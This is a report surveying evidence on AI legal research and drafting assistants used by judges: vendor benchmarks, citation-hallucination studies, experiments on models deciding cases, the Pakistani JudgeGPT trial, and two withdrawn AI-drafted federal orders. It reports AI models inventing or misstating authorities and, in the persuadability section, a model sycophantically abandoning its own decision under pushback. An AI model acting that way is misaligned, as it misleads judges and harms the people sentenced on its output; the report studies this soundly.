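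The choice of products is a bigger problem. The test with the best scores included nothing from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, the two companies that dominate American legal research. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that both were absent, though a Thomson Reuters product was in an earlier Vals test of other legal tasks. Vals AI tests only vendors that agree to it and lets them withdraw before publication. It also disclosed that it had a customer relationship with at least one participant.

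*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports a less flattering test of Westlaw and Lexis, covering the tools they sell for comparing the law of all fifty states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from benefits. The answers came from a survey that lawyers at the U.S. Labor Department compile over six months.

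| Tool | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | Real provisions it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Random guessing would get about 50% on questions like these. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. For instance, it treated a law on child-support deductions as if it covered food-stamp debts. Lexis's tool missed most of the provisions it was supposed to find. It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

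STARA is the Stanford team's own tool, so its score needs careful reading. When the team checked STARA's apparent mistakes, 135 turned out to be laws the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its accuracy to 92%. The team did not fully recheck the commercial tools. A full recheck might raise their scores, because some of their "wrong" answers were right, or lower them, because they got credit wherever they missed the same laws as the government's lawyers. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepted only 300 characters per question. Even so, the gap is probably too wide for these problems to explain, and STARA's result suggests that better design could close much of it.

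None of this tests an assistant on sentencing law, and no independent accuracy test appears to cover the general research assistants that companies now offer to judges. Vendors publish their own tests. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes a benchmark of several hundred tasks written by lawyers, and *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports how experienced attorneys assessed the company's CoCounsel Legal on 50 of them. The seller chose the tasks and decided what counts as passing, though the tests may still be honest. The product is also changing. In July 2026 the company announced its own language model, with self-reported scores, in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026).

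*From Process to Evidence* (2026) says that outside tests of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks. A court that wants to know how often its assistant is wrong would probably have to run its own test.

### Inventing a case and misreading one

Invented legal citations are becoming rare in the best language models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 current models on Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited exist. Working from memory, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of their citations. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Given the same tool, some small open models still invented around a fifth of theirs, mostly because they rarely or never used it.

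A less encouraging American study, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), gave 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the free version of ChatGPT. Among the more than 8,000 case citations checked, the share that did not exist or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.2% for a mid-2024 GPT-4o model, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so there was more to check.

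The two studies don't really conflict. GPT-5.1 is older than the best models in the Thai test, it had no legal database here, and a country's statutes are a smaller and tidier collection than American case law. An AI research assistant with a good legal database should invent very little, so a judge who uses one takes less risk than a judge who pastes a question into a free chatbot.

Neither count includes real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants about a defence of temporary insanity in Missouri. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a decision, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says". A clerk who clicks the link will find a real court opinion on roughly the right subject, and has to read it to notice the problem.

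People don't always check what these tools tell them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case that October in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### One order and twenty propositions

A small error rate adds up over a whole document. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its propositions wrong, and a sentencing order rests on 20 of them. If the errors are independent, then:

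chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The 5% error rate per proposition is invented but not outlandish. At that rate, about a third of answers with eight propositions each would contain an error, which matches the share of wrong answers Magesh and colleagues measured for Westlaw in 2024.

Errors are correlated because propositions share sources. If the assistant treats an overruled case as good law, everything it builds on that case is also wrong. Suppose the 20 propositions form four groups of five, and each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The chance that an order contains an error falls to about 19%, but any order with an error has at least five. The average stays at one error per order.

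The difficulty of the case also matters. An assistant that gets 5% of propositions wrong on average might get 1% wrong in routine cases and 9% wrong in unusual ones. The chance of at least one error in an order with 20 propositions is then 18% in a routine case and 85% in an unusual one. A judge who has been satisfied with the tool in a hundred ordinary burglary cases has learned little about how it will handle an unusual case, where the judge most needs help.

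Checking helps only if it catches the kinds of error the tool makes. If one error in five is an invented case and the others misstate real ones, confirming that every case exists cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, and the chance of at least one error from 64% to 56% (again assuming errors are independent). Reading every authority and catching four errors in five, of whatever kind, cuts that chance to 18%, but takes more than three hours at ten minutes per authority. Magesh and colleagues saw the same dilemma for lawyers, who must either check everything and lose much of the time they saved, or take a risk they can't measure.

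Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs, added some false case summaries written by language models, and asked AI systems to find the faults. Their best system, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, caught 84% of the bad citations, but its published scores imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. The share would presumably be smaller in a real memo, so false alarms would make up even more of the warnings. The system also missed about one in six misstated holdings. Newer models may do better, but if the checker and the research assistant tend to misread the same passages, the checker will catch fewer of the assistant's errors than these results suggest.

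The tests also count every proposition equally, however much an error in it would change a decision, which no appeal court would do. A misstated maximum sentence can add years to someone's prison term, but it counts the same as a wrong page number in an order. A judge therefore can't tell from an overall accuracy figure how often a tool would lead to a wrong sentence.

### Missing law and the judge's use of the answer

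An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the clerk that burglary convictions from other states count under the repeat-offender law, and cites a case that holds this. It omits a later decision that excludes convictions more than ten years old, and the defendant's conviction is twelve years old. Magesh and colleagues would probably have marked this answer accurate, because they counted partly complete answers as correct.

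To measure omissions, a tester needs a complete list of what the tool should have found. Afane and colleagues had a nearly complete list, so they could show that Lexis's tool missed most of the relevant laws. But government lawyers had taken six months to make that list, and it still had at least 135 gaps. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that tests check whether the authority supports each important claim for the right court and date, and count the authorities the answer omits. This seems right, though it would make testing even slower.

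In an ordinary dispute, both sides read the briefs, and each side's lawyer has a strong incentive to find a case the other left out. A bench memo doesn't get this check because it stays in chambers, where the defence can't see it or correct its omissions. A judge could restore some of the check by telling both lawyers which authorities the memo relies on and inviting them to add to the list before the hearing.

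All these tests grade the assistant's text, but a defendant's outcome depends on what the judge does with it. An assistant that is right 80% of the time could improve the decisions of a judge who would be right 70% of the time alone. It could also make them worse if the judge accepts its mistakes and rejects its correct answers. The Vals study had lawyers and machines answer separately, so it didn't measure how well lawyers do with an assistant.

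## Experiments on AI legal reasoning and on judges who consult it

An AI assistant can get every citation right and still recommend the wrong result. To find out how language models reach results, researchers have given them whole cases to decide, including some that human judges had already decided. These experiments matter to a judge who asks an assistant for a draft, but they don't show how the judge will use it. Testing that requires comparing judges who have an assistant with judges who don't, and only one large trial appears to have done so.

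### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 U.S. federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution. Its four versions differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and in whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Only precedent is supposed to matter in such an appeal.

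Precedent strongly affected the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in the earlier experiment, and the judges the opposite. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but this did not work.

The evidence about the judges is thin. If each judge read one version, only about eight read each, and two or three unusual judges could have changed the result substantially. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the defendant's good or bad qualities influenced the judges at the margins.

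A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, also drew on an earlier experiment with judges, this one larger and about a more routine case. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, it compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges, who had to decide which state's law applied to a car accident that injured a passenger whose friend had offered a ride. Some states answer this with a fixed rule, such as the law of the place where the accident happened, while others use a flexible standard, such as the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. The researchers varied whether a rule or a standard applied, where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties were.

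GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges' answers were inconsistent and, according to the law school's report, occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, though they accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may have good reason to depart from the obvious answer. The comparison was also a little unfair to the judges, who would normally have a clerk's memo and briefs from both sides on such a technical question. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that a strong model can apply settled law to clear facts more reliably than a judge working alone.

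### Consistency or blindness

Posner and Saran think that whether this makes the model a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about judging that scholars have argued over for centuries.

The argument for the model is that nobody should lose an appeal for being hard to like. Judges' sympathy is also uneven. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found judges biased against people outside their own group and more lenient towards women. In asylum and immigration cases, results varied enormously between judges even though cases were assigned at random. A decision-maker unaffected by sympathy would avoid at least some of this.

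The case against the model is that experienced judges may have learned when a rule produces a bad result, and sympathy may be how they notice. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are as rigid as the model and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students may follow precedent because their exams reward it, and the model's resemblance to them doesn't show that it decided the appeal wrongly.

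Neither experiment shows much about sentencing, where many sympathetic facts are legally relevant, as Jason Pepper's marriage and recovery from addiction were. We can't learn from a case about precedent whether a model that ignored a flattering portrayal in an appeal would give such facts proper weight when the law calls for it, or still give them too little.

The judges' results also raise a problem for reasoned judgment. Posner describes a gap between how courts justify decisions in public and how judges actually make them, and he notes that models learn from the public justifications. If a judge moved by sympathy asks an AI assistant to draft the opinion, the draft will probably be a fluent discussion of precedent, and an appeal court will have even less chance of discovering the real reason for the decision. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its answer,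 so the published opinion might describe neither the judge's reasoning nor the model's.

### When the better advocate wins

GPT-5 was perfectly consistent on a question with a settled answer, but models are much less consistent when the law is open to argument. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how models interpret the words of legal texts. They found that changing a question's format could change the answer, and that the models' answers differed from human judgments.

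In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the quality of the lawyering changes a model's decision. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of differing ability wrote a total of 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model configurations then acted as judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning enabled. Each judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner.

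The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate should have won about half the time. They measured how far the results departed from that:

persuadability = |A's wins − B's wins| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If advocate A wins 75 trials out of 100, the judge's persuadability is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

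The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, averaged over all pairs of advocates, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The researchers also reversed the order of the parties and, in a separate test, gave the judge a single argument against the result it had reached on the facts alone. The table shows five of the twenty judges.

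| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when the parties swapped places | Result changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning (version 3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

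GPT-5-nano is probably the worst of the five judges, although it seems the most independent in the first column of results. Swapping the parties changed its decision more than half the time. It could probably hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one, so the stronger advocate gained little. A court that tested only whether good advocacy swayed its assistant might therefore choose GPT-5-nano.

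Some of the changes after a swap are noise. With no arguments to read, the Gemini model gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so asking it the same question twice would produce different answers in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. That is enough to explain the 11% of its answers that changed after a swap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so noise on that scale can't explain why 18% of its answers changed. A law clerk could guard against the effect of party order by asking twice, with the parties in a different order each time, and disregarding any answer that changes, though an answer that stays the same could still be wrong.

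### A defendant with a weaker lawyer

Suttle and Lillis point out that a fair hearing requires a judge who can be persuaded, because a judge who has already decided isn't hearing anyone. But the decision has to be the judge's own. If it depends mainly on who argued better, two people with the same case get different results because one had a better lawyer.

Suppose a defendant can reasonably argue that an old burglary conviction doesn't count under a repeat-offender law. If the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried over, the defendant would win the point about 73% of the time with the stronger advocate and about 27% with the weaker one, a difference that could mean years in prison. A judge or clerk who does independent research gives a badly represented defendant some protection, but less if the research comes from an AI assistant whose answer depends on which side wrote the better brief.

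It also matters why the better advocate wins. It may have found a point that its opponent missed, in which case the judge is right to be persuaded, although the other side's client suffers for the lawyer's mistake. Or it may have made the same points in better prose. To test these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. An advocate with the summary beat the same advocate without it in all eight match-ups they tried, so legal content did affect the results. For GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, the win rate with the summary was between 56% and 68%. But giving everyone the summary barely reduced the gap between strong and weak advocates, which suggests that missing arguments explain only a small part of that gap.

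The researchers also asked two law graduates which arguments were more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1's, as the model judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last, although the model judges consistently did. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, hardly better than chance, so their difference from the model judges is at most a hint that the models respond to something lawyers don't value.

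The Texas judge who tested an AI drafting tool suspected that it had adopted the plaintiffs' legal test because they had filed more briefs. Suttle and Lillis's results make this plausible for only some models. All four set-ups of Qwen, a family of open models, favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer.

The study's main limitation is that no human judges decided the same cases based on the same machine-written arguments. Good advocates presumably sway human judges in close cases too, and we don't know whether these models are easier to sway. The advocates were also software, so the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 may be wider or narrower than the gap between an overworked public defender and an experienced prosecutor. The researchers chose hard cases, so the figures would presumably be lower for routine ones.

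Even if models turned out to be no more persuadable than judges, a lawyer who knows which model the court uses could test draft after draft on it until one gets a favorable answer. Lawyers can't rehearse in front of the judge this way. The side with more money and time could test more drafts.

### Victims, doctors and prestigious employers

A model's answers can also depend on who the people in a case are. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two human biases, seeing victims as more moral than other people and letting prestige affect unrelated judgments. In each test, Liu changed one detail of a short story and compared the models' average answers with results from earlier studies of people.

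| Detail changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Her moral character rated 0.5 points higher out of 9 | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |
| A company accused of job discrimination is prestigious | About 3 times the compensation | 1.6 to 3 times |
| An embezzler is a doctor and not a receptionist | Sentence about 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
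| An expert witness is from Ohio State and not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points |

Prestige therefore often affected the models' answers less than people's, while the models were at least as likely to rate victims highly. In the embezzlement story, which is the closest to ordinary sentencing, only one of the four models that answered, DeepSeek V3.1, gave the doctor a much longer sentence than the receptionist. That isn't necessarily bias, since a doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses more trust than a receptionist does.

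This was a small study by one author at a New Jersey high school, and the human figures come from experiments with different stories. Its most useful finding is how much the answers varied. Liu ran each prompt at least ten times and averaged the answers, but a judge would probably ask only once. An average can look fair even when no defendant could rely on getting a result close to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ratings of how likely a death sentence was ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10.

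For *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should share the children's time. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent 1 and Parent 2 in the other. GPT-5 nano gave Adam an average of 2% of the time if he had been violent towards Eve, and gave Eve 22% if she had been violent towards him. With neutral labels, the violent parent got 15% in Adam's role and 5% in Eve's, so the names may well have mattered. Adam and Eve got almost equal shares when each was the parent with depression. Each figure is based on at most 20 answers, some of which differed widely, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

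### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support judges instead of replicating them. The main evidence on what such support does to sitting judges comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups:

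- One group got the assistant and training in how to use it.
- Another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law.
- The third got general training and no assistant.

This design can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of learning to use it. Its size is another advantage, since the trial covered about half of the country's trial judges. Only about a quarter of them had used a language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

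Judges who had both the assistant and the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of a news story, reports that the assistant and appropriate training together raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3%, with no obvious drop in the quality of judgments. That gain is worthwhile, particularly for anyone waiting in jail for a hearing, but it won't quickly clear a backlog of 2.26 million cases. American federal judges might gain less because they have clerks, while Pakistan's trial judges work without support staff.

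The finding about quality is harder to interpret. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, lists a random sample of 50 judgments from before the training and 50 from after it. If 20% of judgments had a serious flaw before the training, the estimated change would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the researchers couldn't distinguish a rise to 35% from chance. The registry also lists judges' own views of the technology's effects, but judges are unlikely to report errors they didn't notice. If the conclusion about quality rests mainly on these measures, it rules out little beyond a severe decline.

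Judges in the same courthouse may have shared the assistant, and those without it could have used ordinary chatbots. Either would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry also called for giving some judges a warning about hallucination along with the tool. A court that handed out the software without a course or a warning shouldn't expect the same results.

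These outcomes don't show whether judges changed their minds. Judges could have resolved 6.3% more cases because the assistant typed up decisions they had already reached, which would leave reasoned judgment intact, or because they simply accepted its conclusions. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the judges' decisions and reasons with the assistant's recommendations.

### From a number to a page of reasons

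There are good reasons not to make up for the lack of evidence by borrowing from the research on risk scores. Those scores had modest effects on decisions, and Virginia's judges gradually lost interest in them.

Ignoring a draft order creates work for a judge, who must then write one or ask a clerk to, while ignoring a risk score does not. The judges with the most cases are therefore the most likely to accept a draft without much thought, and their interest in accepting drafts may grow as they come to depend on the help.

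A draft can also influence a judge without recommending anything. COMPAS gave Judge Horne a risk score, which he could weigh against the rest of the file. An assistant that summarises the file affects what the judge sees first, and perhaps what the judge sees at all. If the summary leaves out the reason a burglar lost his job, the judge may give a longer sentence even though the summary didn't recommend one. Studies that only count how often judges follow recommendations would miss this effect.

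The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions about contract law and then rated answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues'. The AI's answers may simply have been better. But good prose makes errors harder to spot, and if AI can write well enough to impress law professors more than their colleagues do, a judge can't rely on clumsy writing as a warning that the law is wrong.

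Reasons are safer than a score in that a judge can test them. The judge in Loomis could not test the COMPAS scores, but a judge can look up a case that a memo cites or ask the assistant to defend its conclusion. Asking may not help much, however. When Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a one-sided argument in a fresh conversation, the model abandoned its original result 11% of the time. When they showed it its own earlier decision and then the same kind of argument, it did so 55% of the time. They attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A judge who pushes back might mistake the model's agreement for confirmation. GPT-5.1 showed a small difference in the opposite direction, so a judge would have to know how the particular model behaves.

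We need an experiment that deliberately gives judges bad advice from a language model, and nobody appears to have published one with sitting judges. Like a test with false risk scores, it would have to use written cases. One group of judges would decide a case without a memo, another with an accurate machine-written memo, and a third with the same memo altered to rely on an overruled decision. If 10% of judges relied on the overruled decision unaided and 30% did so after reading the altered memo, about 60 judges in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Skeem's sentencing experiment recruited 340. Researchers should also record which judges opened the overruled decision before relying on it, because a judge who reads the case and misses the problem needs a different remedy from one who never looked.

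## How judges use AI assistants and what has gone wrong

Judges who use AI assistants are hard to count because not every one of them says so. The best estimate comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025, they emailed a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied.

Just over 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Westlaw's AI research tool was the most common (38% had used it), followed by ChatGPT (29%). Of the judges who replied, 110 also said what they used AI for:

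| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two figures represent two judges each. About half of the judges said they didn't use AI in their work, but 15 of them had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Some may have thought their use too slight to mention, and others may not count an AI feature inside Westlaw as AI.

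Many of these judges never sentence anyone, including the bankruptcy judges, who had the highest response rate (34%) and were the most likely to use AI weekly or daily. Of the 43 district judges, who impose federal felony sentences, six used an AI tool weekly or daily and 20 had never used one. The survey had no questions about sentencing, so those six may use AI only in civil cases.

### The judges who didn't reply

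Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which accounts for random sampling error but not for any differences between the 112 judges who answered the survey and the 390 who didn't. The true share of judges in the sample who had ever used AI at work could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 had, to 91%, if all of them had.

The researchers leave open which way the bias runs. People tend to answer surveys on subjects that interest them, which would make 60% too high. But the survey went out about six weeks after two federal judges publicly admitted that their staff had used AI to write faulty orders, so judges who used it had a good reason to keep quiet. The first effect is probably stronger, because the researchers promised confidentiality and busy judges with no interest in AI had little reason to open the email. This is a guess, though, and four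 judges wrote back just to say that they don't use AI.

The figures for staff are more likely to be too low, because they come from judges, who can't report use that their clerks hide. Judges reported that others in their chambers used AI for research in 39.8% of cases, and several admitted that they didn't know what their clerks did.

### Rules inside chambers

A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, and some encouraged it. Another 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy. Among district judges, 26% prohibited it, compared with 7% of bankruptcy judges.

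The judges' comments show that their policies differ less than these labels suggest. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI barred using it to generate the content of any order. Another who "formally prohibited" it let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research. The two judges' clerks might work in much the same way. One judge with no official policy didn't care whether a clerk found an answer with AI or by calling a cousin, as long as the answer was right.

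Most judges (61%) either had no training from court administrators or weren't sure whether any had been offered. Some had learned from near misses. One judge's clerk wrote a memo, then out of curiosity asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's memo were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. This story is secondhand, but the error is more worrying for a sentencing judge, who relies on summaries of fact at least as much as on case law.

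### Timelines, questions and first drafts

A few judges have described their use of AI in detail. They are enthusiasts, so their accounts are better evidence of what judges can do with these tools than of what judges usually do.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, begins preparing for a hearing by giving the court filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of each side's claims. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that this replaces 30 minutes to an hour of a clerk's time. Rodriguez may also ask the tool for questions to put to the lawyers or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument.

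Judge Rodriguez, who tested a drafting tool on a voting-law case he had tried, did not at the time use AI to draft the orders he filed. By April 2026 he sometimes did, in areas of law he knows well and after deciding the case himself. Deciding first protects his judgment on the result better than it protects the reasons he gives, because a judge who knows what the answer should be may read a draft mainly to check that it gets there.

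Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she uses AI to make timelines and summarise transcripts for settlement conferences. In technical cases she asks it what questions to put to the parties, and treats it as a "thought partner". Some of its suggestions are junk, she said, but assessing them helps her think. Before sending out orders, she and her clerks also use AI to check them for invented cases.

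Suggesting questions for the lawyers is among the safer uses of an AI tool, because the judge can drop the poor ones and the lawyers answer the rest in open court. A timeline is riskier because, like any summary, it can leave out a fact in the defendant's favour, and the judge may still treat it as a neutral account of the file.

Courts have also begun to buy tools for judges. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot of Learned Hand, the product that writes bench memos. Wu reports that the court has limited it to certain civil motions for now. The company says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use it. Samantha Jessner, one of the Los Angeles judges testing the product, asks it for the controlling California authorities on a subject and then asks more specific questions.

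In Florida, Chief Judge Christopher Patterson's court is testing AI tools on old and active cases. He called the preliminary results "very positive" but gave no figures. Old cases would make a good test, because the court could compare the tool's account of the law with decisions its judges reached without it. The court could make the same comparison in active cases only if a judge wrote down a view before using the tool.

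### A sentencing enhancement and three chatbots

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, has used language models more openly than any other judge. *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) was an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Newsom agreed with his colleagues' decision, which rested on other grounds, but wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges might ask language models what words ordinarily mean. He reasoned that because the models are trained on vast amounts of everyday writing, their answers may reflect how people use a word.

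A few months later, Newsom did this again in a sentencing appeal. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a man had robbed a shop by pointing a gun at the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer term if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the defendant argued that he never touched the cashier. Newsom agreed that earlier rulings bound the court to apply the increase anyway, but he also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. He asked each model ten times, and the 30 answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning, the use of physical force or some physical means to limit a person's movement.

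He thought the small differences made the models more credible, because 30 people would also phrase a definition differently. But repeating the same question ten times doesn't test whether the answer depends on how the judge asks it. Purushothama and colleagues found that changing a question's format could change a model's interpretation of a legal text. A better test would have varied the question, for example by asking whether a gunman physically restrains a cashier by telling him not to move.

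Newsom printed his questions and the models' answers, so anyone could check or criticise them. Defendants learn far less about bench memos. But the defendant in *Deleon* saw the answers only after the court had ruled. This did not harm him, because precedent decided the issue and the models' definition, if anything, favoured him. If a judge ever relies on such answers to lengthen a sentence, *Gardner* suggests that the defence should see them first.

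### China's similar-case systems

American judges mostly choose their own AI tools and can ignore them, whereas China's Supreme People's Court has promoted their use. Its 2020 guidance requires judges to search for similar decided cases in some situations, such as when no clear rule exists or when the case will go to the court's adjudication committee, a panel of senior judges. Software that automatically suggests similar cases speeds up these searches, and some local courts have used programs that warn judges when a proposed sentence departs from the usual range. Drafting tools came later, with a court in Shenzhen introducing a language-model system in 2024 that helps judges from the filing of a case to the draft judgment.

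Under the Chinese guidance, if the defence relies on one of the Supreme People's Court's official guiding cases, the judge must state in the judgment whether the court followed it and why. American defendants lack this protection. But a warning that a sentence is unusual puts pressure on the judge to choose a more typical one, particularly if superiors can see the warning. Virginia's tick box put similar pressure on judges, who had to explain their decision if they diverted an offender without a tick. The Supreme People's Court insisted in 2022 that AI may only assist and that judges must make the decisions, but outsiders have little means of finding out how often Chinese judges change a sentence after a warning.

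### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings in civil cases that contained many false statements. Neals was deciding whether a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company, could go ahead. Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law in a suit by a teachers' union and others.

Neither judge explained publicly what had happened until Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them in October. Their replies, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025), are the main evidence of what went wrong inside chambers. The letters, Grassley (2025) to Neals and Grassley (2025) to Wingate, set out the false statements in summaries of the complaints that lawyers had filed.

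| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern, against chambers policy | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to draft from public court filings |
| Check that chambers skipped | The usual levels of review, including a citation check | The same |
| What was false | Two quotes attributed to the defendants, quotes attributed to court decisions, and the outcomes of cited cases | Names of parties, the wording of the statute, facts about the case, and sworn statements by four people who appear nowhere in it |
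| Who found it | The defendants' lawyers, 22 days later | The defendants' lawyers, two days later |
| What changed | A written ban on generative AI and stricter review | Review by a second clerk, and printed copies of all cited cases |

The two judges give almost the same explanation, that an early draft went onto the court's public record before anyone had reviewed it. Neither says how this happened or whether he had read the draft, which is the most important question for reasoned judgment. The false statements were a proofreading failure if the judge had read the file, decided the case and told a clerk what to write, but otherwise the parties briefly had a federal court ruling that no judge had made.

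Wingate comes closest to an answer. In August he called the mistakes "clerical", and he later explained in his letter to the court administrators that he meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. He may be right, but nobody else can check this, just as nobody could check Judge Horne's statement about the COMPAS scores.

The new rules don't address the errors very well. Wingate now has clerks print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. This would expose an invented case, but the complaints Grassley listed were about parties, a statute and sworn statements. A second clerk might catch those by comparing the order with the case file. Neals replaced a spoken ban on AI with a written one, although his intern had already ignored the spoken ban and a law school rule against using AI. He has also strengthened the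 review that was skipped, which would have been the better safeguard. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought he would have done better to embrace the technology.

Neals's ban exempts common research tools with built-in AI because chambers can't avoid the AI in them. He notes that his citation checker also uses AI.

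If the researchers had surveyed Neals in the spring of 2025, he could honestly have said that nobody in his chambers used AI to research opinions, because the intern who did hadn't told him.

### Getting an explanation

The parties in both cases quickly got a corrected ruling but had more trouble getting an explanation. Wingate refused to restore the faulty order to the public record or to say what had caused the errors, writing that "no further explanation is warranted". He still won't restore it because he thinks doing so would cause confusion, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (2025). A copy survives as an attachment to one of the lawyers' motions.

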